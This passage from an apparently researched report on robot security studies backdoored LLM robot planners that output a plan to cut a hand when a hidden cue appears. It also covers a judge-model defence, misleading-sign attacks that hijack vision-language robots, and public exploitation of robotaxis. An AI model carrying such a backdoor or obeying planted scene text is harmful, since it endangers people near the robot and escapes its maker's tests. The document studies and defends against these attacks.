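The team used seven open models, the largest with about eight billion parameters, and trained the add-ons on 5,000 examples of household activities. Each add-on had two cues. The planners scored between 97.3% and 100% for producing the harmful plan when a cue was present, and at least 99.4% for avoiding harmful steps when there was no cue.

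The scoring gives partial credit. The harmful plan has three steps (find a knife, pick it up, cut a hand), and each is worth a third. An innocent plan for slicing an apple contains the first two and would score 67%. But the partial credit can't have inflated the results much. If a share $f$ of the plans contained all three steps and every other plan contained two, the score would be

$$f + \tfrac{2}{3}(1-f),$$

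so even the lowest score, 97.3%, means that about 92% of the plans or more were complete.

Ordinary performance tests wouldn't reveal the backdoor. Al Nahian and colleagues ran five of the planners on six household tasks in a simulator without any cue. Each planner's average success rate was slightly higher with the backdoor than without it. Success on individual tasks rose or fell widely, so a buyer who noticed a drop would have little reason to suspect tampering. One planner's success at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while its success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%.

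A more specific test, in which a buyer adds meaningless words to harmless requests one at a time, might work. When the researchers planted ten cues in one model, unrelated words set off the harmful plan 2.5% of the time. If those accidents were independent, a buyer who tried 100 words would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one harmful plan. The accidents may well cluster around particular words or tasks, so the real chance could be lower. The researchers leave testing defences to future work.

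The researchers also tried the attack on a robot arm mounted on a Segway base, using a toy knife and a toy hand, and the robot carried out the harmful plan. They don't report how many attempts they made. The demonstration also depended on a cutting routine that accepts a hand as a target, and a robot whose routine accepted only food would have stopped at the last step.

Someone tampered with this planner before it went into service, so these results don't support the claim that people can exploit an intact robot. They do show that a maker could inspect all of the robot's code, run its usual tests and find nothing wrong. The experiments leave out closed commercial models and work outside the home.

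### The paired defence

Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* reports that the Binghamton University team presented the attack and a defence together at the 2026 IROS robotics conference. Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) describe the defence in *PROTEA*: a second language model checks whether a plan is harmful before the robot carries it out.

The judge has to detect harm that is spread over several steps. In one example plan, the robot pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it, with ordinary steps in between. The simplest version of the defence shows the judge the whole plan and everything in the room. Another version leaves out objects that the plan doesn't involve. The full version checks one step at a time and keeps a record of how each step has changed the room, so it can take account of the bleach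 when the robot reaches for the cup.

To test these versions, the researchers took 750 harmless household plans from a simulator and wrote 91 harmful behaviours to insert into them. In the easiest cases the harmful steps came in a block at the start or end, and in the hardest at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. Six language models each served as the judge. In the table, "caught" is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged, and "correct alarms" is the share of flagged plans that were harmful.

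| Judge | Whole plan: caught | Whole plan: correct alarms | Step by step: caught | Step by step: correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

For these three models, checking step by step caught almost no extra harmful plans and produced many more false alarms. The judges flagged a robot for approaching a rubbish bin, or for throwing away clean towels, which is wasteful but harmless. The other three models did worse when checking the whole plan at once. Llama 3.3 caught 78.7% of harmful plans, Mixtral 53.2% and Phi-4 50.7%. Checking step by step helped these models considerably. A maker would therefore have to test the defence again whenever it changed the judge.

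False alarms would matter more in a home than in this test, because nearly every plan in a home is harmless. If a judge catches a share $r$ of harmful plans and a share $p$ of its alarms are correct, then the share of harmless plans that it stops is

$$r\,\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{harmful}}}{N_{\text{harmless}}},$$

where the last fraction compares the numbers of harmful and harmless plans in the test. Suppose for illustration that the numbers were equal. Grok-3-mini would then stop about 7% of harmless plans when it judged them whole and about 43% when it judged them step by step. A robot with 20 jobs a day would be interrupted once or twice in the first case and eight or nine times in the second.

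Altaweel and colleagues tested the judges on plans the researchers had written rather than on the output of the backdoored planners. A plan to cut a hand would probably be among the easier ones to catch, but an attacker who knew about the judge could choose a subtler harm. The study includes no attacker who adapts to the defence. All six models were worst at noticing the loss of important items such as keys and wallets. Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, told Popular Science that the system is "reasonably accurate", which seems fair for the better judges. The defence also assumes that the judge is trustworthy and has a correct description of the room.

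### Text in the surroundings as an instruction

A robot that can read may follow words in its surroundings as instructions. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes a set of attacks called CHAI, in which text in a robot's view changes the decisions of a model that handles both images and language. The researchers, from UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins, tested the attacks on autonomous driving, drones making an emergency landing and drones on a search mission. They used generative AI to choose wording that the model was likely to follow. According to Liu, Guo and colleagues, the tests used both simulation and physical scenes.

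Misleading signs fit the idea of a behavioural vulnerability better than the colourful patches do. A patch makes the policy respond to a pattern that means nothing to a person, whereas with a misleading sign the camera works and the model reads the words correctly. Liu, Guo and colleagues attribute the mistake to the authority the robot gives the words. They count 10 attacks of this kind among their 58, but only 5 of the 61 defences address them.

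The review points out that a filter for malicious text wouldn't solve the problem, because the words may be innocent, as on a sign that reads "Turn left". It recommends that a robot keep track of where each piece of information came from and what that source is allowed to change. Text in the scene could then inform the robot about its surroundings without replacing the task its owner set.

That rule would stop a sign from sending a delivery robot to a new address. It would do less against a sign that says the pavement is closed, because a useful robot has to obey such signs and a stranger can print one. Anderson and Shumailov's point about authenticating the public applies here too, since a road sign carries no proof of who put it up. The robot's maker faces much the same tradeoff as with the safety buffers in a planner. A robot that gives signs less weight is harder to mislead but more likely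 to ignore a real warning and drive into wet cement.

### From a component to a whole system

Most of these experiments attack one part of a robot, usually the model. The best evidence on whether such results carry over to a complete product comes from cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested traffic-sign recognition in commercial vehicles for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. Earlier papers had shown that cheap physical alterations could hide a sign from a recognition model or make the model detect a sign that wasn't there, but those papers had mostly tested academic models.

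Some of the published attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular commercial system, but overall they succeeded much less often than the earlier papers suggest. The researchers identified a likely reason, a feature they call spatial memorisation. Once the car has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has passed the sign's location, even if later camera frames don't show the sign.

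This memory affects the two kinds of attack in opposite ways. Suppose the car sees the sign in $n$ frames and a single recognition is enough to store it. If an attacker hides a real sign with probability $h$ in each frame, or gets the car to recognise a fake one with probability $a$, and the frames are independent, the chances of success are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = h^n \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1-(1-a)^n.$$

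Over 30 frames, an attack with a 95% chance of hiding the sign in each frame succeeds only 21% of the time, while a fake sign with a 5% chance of being recognised in each frame succeeds 79% of the time. A test of the recognition model alone would wrongly rank the hiding attack as the more effective of the two. Real frames aren't independent and real systems may need more than one recognition, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

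Other parts of a robot can also weaken an attack. In their review, Liu, Guo and colleagues split a successful attack into four stages: the model accepts the malicious aim, the plan changes, the robot turns the plan into actions, and those actions have the intended physical effect. If each stage succeeded 90% of the time given the one before, the whole attack would succeed 66% of the time. They note that attacks often fail at the later stages because the robot can't reach the object, lacks the necessary skill or is stopped by a collision limit. They recommend reporting planning success separately from physical success. The Binghamton scores of 97.3% to 100% measure only planning. In the simulator, the backdoored planners completed between 45% and 71% of their ordinary tasks on average, so their harmful plans might often fail too.

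An attack can also get stronger inside a complete robot. A wrong movement changes what the camera sees next, and the new view can lead to another wrong movement. In a simple model, the robot's error at each step is

$$e_{t+1} = \lambda e_t + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the small error that the attacker adds and $\lambda$ describes how the robot responds to being off course. Let $\delta$ be 1 mm. If the robot corrects a tenth of its error at each step, so that $\lambda = 0.9$, the total never exceeds 10 mm. If each error instead grows by a tenth, the robot is 164 mm off course after 30 steps. A test of single outputs would give the same result for both robots. Pose, viewpoint, lighting and the layout of objects matter too, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, note that the same trigger can be harmless in one state and hazardous in another.

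A high attack success rate against a model alone is weak evidence about the risk from the finished robot, which could be higher or lower. Estimating that risk requires knowing whether the robot retains earlier observations, whether it corrects its own errors, and which actions its separate controllers will block. An independent check helps most when it doesn't share the model's weaknesses. If the planner and its judge belong to the same model family or rely on the same false description of the room, one attack may defeat both.

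### Retraining as a remedy

When a weakness comes from training, the natural remedy is more training. Engineers collect attacks that work, add them to the training examples and fit the policy again. In its general form, this means looking for parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; L(\theta, \delta),$$

where $L$ is the policy's loss and $\Delta$ is the set of attacks that the engineers consider. The inner step finds the worst attack in that set and the outer step adjusts the policy to withstand it. Training gives no direct protection against attacks outside $\Delta$, and for a large model the inner step finds only a bad attack, not necessarily the worst.

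Retraining can fix weaknesses in learned behaviour. Shi and colleagues used the disturbances they had discovered to make their walking controller more robust. Gleave and colleagues retrained their victims against the opponent that lay on the ground, and the victims learned to beat it. Retraining also adds little or no computation while the robot runs, whereas a step-by-step judge has to call a language model before every action.

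But Gleave and colleagues then repeated their attack on the retrained victims and found new opponents that beat them. The most thorough test of this cycle used the board game Go. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences on programs that play better than any human. Two retrained the program against known attacks, and the third changed the network's architecture. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained opponents, and most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the old one. Go has exact rules and takes little computation to simulate, so retraining ought to be easier there than on a robot. However, the attackers had to train against each defended program. A robot maker could make this harder by keeping its policy private and limiting how often strangers can experiment with the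 robot.

Backdoors are a harder case because the maker doesn't know which cue to train against. Liu, Guo and colleagues cite an attack, *INFUSE*, that is designed to survive later fine-tuning, the extra training a buyer might use to adapt a model. They recommend checking where the training data and add-ons came from. They treat retraining as a foundation for other protections, not a complete solution. Robot makers who use a closed model through an online service may not be able to retrain it.

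When an engineer patches an ordinary bug, they can read the changed lines and often explain why the fault can't recur. After retraining, the main evidence that the repair worked is that the new policy passes the tests the maker thought to run. Those have to include the old tests, because changing parameters to handle one situation also affects the robot's behaviour in others. They should also include a new attack on the retrained policy, using at least as much effort as the attack that exposed the original weakness.

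## Observation of deployed robots

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose both the robot and the attack. Field studies and news reports show what people do to robots when nobody has asked them to. Much of it is plain violence, but in several cases people took advantage of a robot's caution or obedience.

### Children in an Osaka shopping centre

The most careful field studies come from a shopping centre in Osaka. In work presented in 2015, Dražen Brščić, Takayuki Kanda and colleagues sent a remotely operated robot, Robovie 2, around the building. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, the robot politely asked anyone who blocked its path to step aside, and moved off in the opposite direction if they didn't. Children repeatedly blocked it on purpose, mostly when in groups with no adult nearby. Some then hit and kicked it,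 and one called it an idiot eight times.

Kicking a robot takes no understanding of how it behaves, but blocking this one worked because of its rule about turning back. Any child who stood still in its path could send it the other way. The thieves in Colledanchise's example use boxes to do much the same thing. The children could have tried to take the robot somewhere, but they don't seem to have wanted to.

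The researchers then gave the robot a way to escape. They built a statistical model of when abuse happens and combined it with a simulation of pedestrians. The robot estimated its risk from how long people had been interacting with it, how crowded the area was, and whether the people nearby were taller than 1.4 metres. When the risk was high, it headed for a busier area or a taller person. This reduced abuse in the real shopping centre. However, Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024) point out in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* that the robot had to interrupt its task to get away, so the children were still stopping it from working.

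The escape rule also depends on the attackers being small children. Treating height as a sign of safety is sensible in that case, but it would lead the robot to move towards an adult thief.

Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues asked the children why they abused the robot. Over 13 days of observation they obtained 23 usable interviews with children aged five to nine, all of whom had seriously abused the robot, including by physical contact. Most were curious about how it would react or enjoyed abusing it. About three-quarters described it as human-like, only 13% called it machine-like, and about half thought their behaviour caused it stress or pain. The study doesn't show that a human-like robot attracts more abuse, because the researchers didn't interview the children who left the robot alone, who may also have thought it human-like. But if many children block a robot to see what happens, a robot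 that responds by talking and turning round may reward them.

Nishiwaki and colleagues tried a less pleasant response, which was to have the robot get angry. They tracked its anger $A$ on a scale from 0 to 100. After each period of $t$ seconds, the new value is

$$A' = \begin{cases}\min(100,\; A + 2t) & \text{if someone is in the way,}\\ \max(0,\; A - 0.5t) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The robot shows mild anger from 65, which takes about half a minute of blocking by a child, and strong anger from 95, which takes about 48 seconds. A child who blocked it for 20 seconds and then left it alone for 80 would never see it show anger.

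The team tested furious anger, quiet anger and scolding on children in a laboratory. Only furious anger, with a loud, fast voice and a swinging arm, reduced how often the children obstructed the robot. Few shopping centres would want a robot that shouts at young children. The team also tested only one child at a time, because earlier research had found that abuse is very hard to stop once a group joins in, so the experiment doesn't show whether anger would work on a group in a shopping centre.

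### Vandalism and exploitation

Colledanchise lists several attacks that needed only force. In 2015 someone in Philadelphia decapitated hitchBOT, a robot that had hitchhiked across Canada, and a man in Moscow hit a robot with a baseball bat while it pleaded for help. The same force would damage a machine that makes no decisions, such as a bicycle, so these attacks provide no evidence about how the robots made theirs.

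Some incidents combine vandalism with exploitation. SFist (2024) describes a man stuck inside a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco while people sprayed graffiti on it for several minutes. Painting a car is ordinary vandalism, but the vandals had time to do it because the car stood still while they were around it. Such cases can be sorted by whether the robot's own decisions helped the attacker, as they did in three well-documented cases from San Francisco.

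### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In 2023 Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous group that campaigns against cars, began stopping driverless Waymo and Cruise taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* says that each car was stuck until a technician came to reset it. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* attributes dozens of these incidents to the group over a few months. A reporter from Mission Local (2023) went out with its members one night in July and watched them stop three cars. On their best night that week they had stopped about ten, sometimes catching the same car twice.

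The companies didn't tell KQED why a cone stops their cars. According to Mission Local, the cars treat cones as signs of an emergency, but a Waymo spokesperson called the activists' understanding of the cars incorrect and described the protest as vandalism. Schneier (2023), in *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone*, relays the group's guess that the cone partly blocks the laser sensors on the roof. If Mission Local is right, the car correctly recognises a cone and applies a cautious rule, which is a clear behavioural vulnerability. If the group is right, the attack is closer to blinding a sensor, although stopping is still the right response.

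Either way, uncertainty makes the car stop. Ziwen Wan, whose team found the over-cautious rules in Apollo and Autoware, told the reporter that developers make these cars as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be serious. He hadn't studied Waymo's or Cruise's software, so his comment supports the explanation but doesn't confirm it. A human driver might also stop for a cone, but would then get out and move it, so the weakness comes partly from having nobody in the car who can do that.

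According to Schneier, the activists got the idea by chance when a few of them saw a car that seemed disabled, with a cone on its bonnet. They didn't know whether the cone had stopped the car, so they tried it. They needed no theory of how the cars worked. One sighting and one experiment were enough, whereas studies of how outsiders infer a robot's rules usually assume patient observation.

Cruise said in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) that the cones had little impact on its fleet. A rough calculation supports this. KQED reported about 100 Waymos on the road at any time and 300 Cruise cars at night, before the regulator told Cruise to halve its fleet. Over an eight-hour night, those 400 cars would provide 192,000 minutes of service. Mission Local reported that recovery crews could arrive within ten minutes, so ten stopped cars would lose about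 100 minutes in total, or 0.05% of service. Even if each car lost an hour, the figure would be 0.3%.

Lost fleet time is a poor measure of harm to everyone else, though. On the night Mission Local describes, the group left two cars in the middle of Steiner Street. The city's transport agency refused to endorse the protest because disabled cars can get in the way of emergency crews and buses. The activists tried to avoid cars with passengers, but at least once they missed a woman behind tinted windows, who swore at them. The regulator also decided against them, voting 3–1 in August 2023 to let both companies carry passengers at all hours.

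### Standing in front of a passenger's car

On a Saturday morning in September 2024, a Waymo carrying a 28-year-old woman stopped at a red light in San Francisco. The San Francisco Chronicle's *S.F. woman's viral video shows her trapped in a Waymo* (2024) reports that a man stood in front of the car and refused to leave, and that a second man joined him. They wanted her phone number. In The San Francisco Standard's *Viral video captures men trapping woman in Waymo* (2024), she says the first man stood there to make the car stop completely. According to KQED, her video shows the men gesturing at her from in front of the car and her asking them to move. She said the encounter lasted a few minutes.

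The men probably chose their position deliberately, and the car did what it should, since no acceptable design would let it drive at a person. Colledanchise has a category for attacks that use a robot to reach someone else. He expected criminals to modify the robot first, for instance by fitting it with a gun, but these men did not modify the car.

A human taxi driver would have stopped too, but could then have reversed, sounded the horn, argued or got out, and the men couldn't have been sure which. They could be fairly sure what a driverless car would do. This was not an isolated incident. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* summarises Washington Post interviews with four Waymo passengers, three of them women, about dangerous situations in the cars. Four interviews can't show how common the problem is, but they suggest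 that other people have discovered the same tactic.

### Fifty orders to one street

Colledanchise imagined a criminal using 1,000 pizza orders to jam the roads around a hospital. Something similar happened in July 2025, on a smaller scale and for fun. Bedigan (2025) reported that Riley Walz, a software engineer, gathered 50 people at a dead-end street in San Francisco, where they all ordered a Waymo at the same time. SFist (2025) adds that nobody took a ride and that Waymo charged each participant a $5 no-show fee, which comes to about $250 in total.

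According to Fortune (2026), Waymo responded to the pile-up by disabling rides until the next morning. Bedigan describes the shutdown as limited to the immediate area. Most of the other details, including the figure of 50, come from the organiser, Walz, who enjoyed the publicity.

Customers were entitled to place each of these orders, and the cars drove where the service sent them. As with the pizzas, the main weakness was in the ordering system. A jam like this can also happen without a prank. KQED reports that by the summer of 2023, dozens of robotaxis had gathered in a residential cul-de-sac, apparently by themselves.

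Waymo could patch this by capping the number of cars it sends to one street. It would have to choose the cap carefully, because 50 people leaving a concert also order cars to the same place at the same time.

### What operators did afterwards

In its best-documented responses to these cases, Waymo restored service or dealt with the people involved. It threatened to report people who put cones on its cars to the police, and it shut down rides after the mass order. After the harassment case, it publicly apologised to the passenger in a message preserved by the AI Incident Database. No public report seems to show that either company changed how its cars respond to a cone.

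The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo also made its cars drive more assertively. One pedestrian was startled when a car began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front. A more assertive car may stall less often in traffic, but it still has to wait for someone who refuses to move. Waymo also updated its Passenger Safety Plan in January 2026, but its *Advice Letter 0004* links the update to a larger service area, not to any incident.

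People are still the main way to free a stuck car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a Waymo that sat unresponsive while bystanders shouted at it to move. A police officer scanned a code on the car to reach Waymo's staff, got in after about 30 seconds, and needed nearly another minute to take manual control and drive it away. By Waymo's count the episode took under three minutes, which is a long time to block an ambulance or to sit in a car with two men outside it.

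Remote help also has limited capacity, as a power cut in San Francisco showed in December 2025. Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre at Stanford University, quotes Waymo's explanation that its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from staff. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday, and the surge of requests created a backlog. Some stalled robotaxis also blocked others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

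A simple model shows how fast such a backlog can grow. If requests arrive at a rate of $\lambda$ per minute and staff can answer only $\mu$, a car that asks for help after $t$ minutes has to wait

$$W(t) = \frac{(\lambda-\mu)\,t}{\mu}$$

minutes. With invented figures of 12 requests and 10 answers a minute, 120 cars are waiting after an hour, and the next one waits 12 minutes. No attacker caused the jam in December. But an attacker who could make many cars unsure at once would benefit from the same shortage of staff, and that is a reason to count remote operators as part of the system under attack.

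### Comparison with the 2021 predictions

These cases needed very little skill.

| Case | What people relied on | What they needed | Reported effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping-centre robot | The robot turned back when someone blocked it | Standing in the way | Interrupted work, some blows |
| Traffic cones, 2023 | The car stopped and nobody aboard could remove the cone | A cone | Blocked lanes, call-outs for technicians |
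| Passenger harassment, 2024 | The car would not drive at a person | Standing in the way | A frightened passenger |
| Mass order, 2025 | The service accepted every order | 50 customers and about $250 | A jam, rides disabled overnight |

Colledanchise was right that attackers would need no knowledge of cybersecurity. Walz is a software engineer and Safe Street Rebel includes tech workers, but neither his prank nor their protest involved any code. Colledanchise also predicted the mass order fairly well, although he imagined a criminal with a bot and Walz used volunteers.

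He was less accurate about motives. He suggested that economic anxiety and fear of losing jobs to robots might drive these attacks, and that nation-states, criminal organisations or radical groups might sponsor them. The people in these cases were instead curious, bored, politically annoyed or harassing a woman. The coners come closest to his prediction, but they mainly objected to cars and to companies using their city as a testing ground. There doesn't appear to be a well-documented case of thieves herding a robot into an alley, or of people exploiting the behaviour of delivery robots or humanoids in public on the scale of the robotaxi cases. The reports from 2026 mostly concern stalled robotaxis and how to move them.

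Colledanchise also expected attacks on a robot's intelligence to be harder to detect than violence, and he thought that being distributed would help to hide a mass order. Waymo evidently noticed the pile-up, because it shut the service down the same evening, and a cone on a bonnet is easy to see. These cases aren't strong evidence against him, since an attack that nobody detects never reaches the news.

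His forecast that accidents would outnumber attacks is plausible but hard to check. By accidents he mostly meant mistakes by users and programmers, while the available counts cover cars that got in the way for any reason. San Francisco's police and fire departments told KQED that robotaxis interfered with rescue work in 55 incidents over six months, but those reports don't sort the causes into his categories.

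### Missing rates and unclear motives

Journalists favour attacks that are funny or frightening. Some attackers want the attention, but a thief would avoid it. One of Safe Street Rebel's posts had 4.6 million views within days, and about 35 media outlets asked for interviews. Walz's prank shows how much can go unreported. Fifty people took part and Waymo disabled rides, yet the story became widely known only when he published it three months later.

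To compare robots, cities or designs, researchers would need to know the number of attacks per hour that robots spend in public. A rough estimate for the coners' busiest night is ten stops over 3,200 robot-hours (400 cars for eight hours), or one stop per 320 hours. But that was one group's peak in a week of protest, by its own count, so the usual rate must have been much lower.

Operators could measure this better because they have records of both stops and operating hours, but they have been reluctant to share them. City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) states that Cruise and Waymo didn't disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly. The city relied partly on about 50 written reports from its own firefighters. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that, more than two years later, Waymo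 still said little when it appeared before state regulators after the power cut.

Even a complete count of stalls wouldn't show which ones people caused deliberately. In a collision report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, Waymo (2024) describes a cyclist who passed in front of a stationary car, slowed, reached out and touched it, backed up slightly, dropped the bicycle and then fell. This could have been a staged accident, a protest or someone losing their balance, and the report gives only Waymo's account. In August 2023, SFist (2023) reported that the explanation for one robotaxi jam had changed from poor phone reception, caused by crowds at a music festival, to a pedestrian deliberately interfering with a car.

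## What vulnerability records count and leave out

Robotaxi companies don't publish how often people exploit their cars' behaviour, but security researchers publish the flaws they find in robots, and public registers collect them. These records support a serious objection to spending effort on behavioural vulnerabilities. Many robots are so poorly protected against ordinary intruders that manufacturers should arguably fix that first.

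### The case for fixing ordinary flaws first

*From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), by the security company IOActive, describes tests of three consumer robots: a lawnmower, a window cleaner and a wearable powered exoskeleton. The testers found 38 vulnerabilities and rated 16 critical and 14 high. All three robots let outsiders reach critical functions without a password or other credential. From one lawnmower, the testers confirmed that they could command any of 267 others. The exoskeleton accepted motor commands from strangers up to 70 metres away.

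The testers also needed less expertise than such work used to require. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cybersecurity AI*, the research paper behind IOActive's account, that anyone with current AI tools can now automate attacks that once took deep knowledge of robot software. Given only each product's name, an AI agent did most of the analysis, while people guided it and stepped in when a test reached a manufacturer's servers. Colledanchise distinguished behaviour threats from ordinary attacks partly because the attackers need no knowledge of computer security. If AI tools supply that knowledge, nearly as many people can carry out ordinary attacks.

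Ordinary flaws also expose more robots at once. The thieves with the boxes have to be in the street and can rob only one robot at a time, but SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers* describes robot mowers, each weighing over 200 pounds, that all shared one administrator password. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* describes an engineer who wanted to steer his own DJI vacuum with a games controller and found he could control about 6,700 vacuums.

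An intruder who controls a robot's motors can drive it into the alley, so protecting its route planning achieves little while the intruder can still get in. The remedies for intrusion are also well known and rarely limit the robot's useful behaviour. IOActive recommended encryption, authentication and secure default settings in 2017, and none of the three robots in the new study had them. RAND, an American research institute, takes the milder position that existing best practice for such machines could mitigate the risks in most settings if people applied it properly. *Hacking Embodied AI*, by the security company Recorded Future, recommends tougher procurement, tighter network controls and continuous monitoring for vulnerabilities.

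IOActive sells security assessments and its partner Alias Robotics built the AI agent, so both have a commercial interest in the findings. Three robots chosen by the testers are also not enough to estimate a failure rate for robots in general. But the findings are specific, and the manufacturers' reactions are not reassuring. Hypershell, which makes the exoskeleton, replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions".

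The objection is convincing for a company whose lawnmowers share a password. It is weaker for a robotaxi operator that has already secured its network, because fixing all 38 flaws would not prevent people from stopping its cars with a traffic cone or by standing in the road. The records also include weaknesses that nobody is known to have exploited. When TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety* described a critical flaw in factory robots made by Universal Robots, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had no reports of anyone exploiting it. The people who took control of the mowers and vacuums were a security researcher and a hobbyist, whereas members of the public in San Francisco exploited the way robotaxis behave. Intrusions are easier to hide than a cone on a bonnet, though, so this comparison may be biased towards the behavioural cases.

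### The database of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the DEF CON hacker conference, started an open database of publicly known weaknesses in robots, drones and related AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports the group's first analysis, which used data up to 16 November.

| Finding | Records | Share |
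|---|---|---|
| Attackable over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Attacker has to touch the hardware | 8 of 1,134 | 0.7% |
| Robot-specific, attackable over a network with no login or user action | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot-specific, with a confirmed fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot-specific, with possible serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

The first figure is the most striking, but it also covers AI software and drones. Robot-specific records seem to make up less than a quarter of the total. Their low rate of confirmed fixes is more worrying, especially as the rate for AI software was 90%, though some of the other 128 robot flaws may have fixes that nobody has confirmed. The safety figure is the group's own judgement of what could happen.

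Modern Robotics & A.I. doesn't explain how the group chose its records or what it accepted as confirmation of a fix. The security company VicOne, which helped build the database, states that it uses findings from its research lab directly in its commercial products. That is a reason to publish the selection rules, but it doesn't make the figures wrong.

The eight hardware records do not show that physical attacks on robots are rare. The records are classified by how an attacker reaches the machine, and "nearby" means within range of its Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Colledanchise's thieves change the street, and they need no connection to the robot or contact with it until they pick it up. None of the reported categories clearly covers this kind of attack.

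### From report to repair: the Unitree G1

In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two flaws in the Unitree G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid that Bao and colleagues used for their collision tests. Each could give an intruder full control of the computer that runs the robot's movement. The flaws are numbered CVE-2026-76639 and CVE-2026-76640 under Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), an international scheme that gives each publicly disclosed flaw its own number so that people know they are discussing the same one.

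According to Xakep, a Russian computer-security magazine, the flaws affect hardware revision V1.0 with firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2, and Laflamme reproduced them on four robots. Unitree fixed a related fault in its cloud service in July, before he published. At the end of August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) still described the fixed firmware versions as unverified. By December, Modern Robotics & A.I. had reported that, according to Laflamme, Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. The update reportedly blocks the attack, but he hadn't checked this himself.

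IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes similar, earlier flaws in two of Unitree's humanoids and two of its four-legged robots, which were still in the firmware on 20 September 2025. Even so, an owner of a G1 EDU in late 2026 could compare two version numbers and know what to install. The Universal Robots flaw, CVE-2026-8153, is even easier to check for, because it affects every version of the PolyScope 5 software before 5.25.1, which contains the fix.

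A robot that thieves can herd with boxes would go through the same steps less smoothly.

| Step | Unitree G1 EDU | Robot led astray by boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Laflamme reported flaws to Unitree | Anyone could report the behaviour |
| Decision that it is a vulnerability | Clear, because intruders gain control | Doubtful, because the attack is physical |
| Affected versions | Firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 | Perhaps every version that can plan a detour |
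| Fix | New firmware and a corrected cloud service | A new rule about detours, possibly at some cost to deliveries |
| Check of the fix | Repeat the attack and see whether it fails | Try many streets and many arrangements of boxes |

The robot could get a CVE number even if it had no patch, because the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) state that the organisations issuing numbers should do so whether or not a fix exists. The difficulty comes earlier, in deciding whether there is a vulnerability at all.

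### Whether the boxes would qualify

The CVE definition is wider than the one in *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, which requires a mistake in software or hardware. The CVE definition also includes conditions or behaviours that let someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". An owner who sends a robot to the pharmacy surely expects it not to go to thieves instead. A stolen robot is also no longer available to its owner, and a decrease in availability is a security impact under the CVE rules.

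The rules advise against counting physical attacks unless the product has a specific security feature, supported claim or policy that defends against them. Physical theft alone doesn't count. This exception would have an odd effect if one company advertised that its robot resists being herded and another had never considered the problem. If thieves herded both robots, the first could qualify for a vulnerability number because its defence failed, but the second might not because it had no defence.

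Adding a detector might not help a company qualify. Under the latest version of the rules, in force since 25 August 2026, getting past an inherently imperfect detection method shouldn't normally count. A program that notices suspicious detours would be such a method. Thieves who learned to stay below its alarm threshold would have found a real weakness, but it probably wouldn't qualify for a number unless the detector was fundamentally ineffective or had a specific flaw.

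A determined researcher with a cooperative manufacturer could probably still get a number for the box robbery. If the manufacturer decides that its product has a vulnerability, the numbering authorities should agree. An authority that can't reach a clear decision should lean towards issuing a number, so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. Placing a box on a pavement also may not count as a physical attack in the intended sense, since the rules' examples are theft, damage, destruction and access to components such as memory chips.

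The mass order of Waymos in 2025 has a better chance of being counted as a vulnerability. The rules advise against counting attacks that only overwhelm a service, but a failure to implement common defences against them may count. A limit on how many cars a service sends to one dead-end street looks like such a defence.

### Weaknesses of learned behaviour

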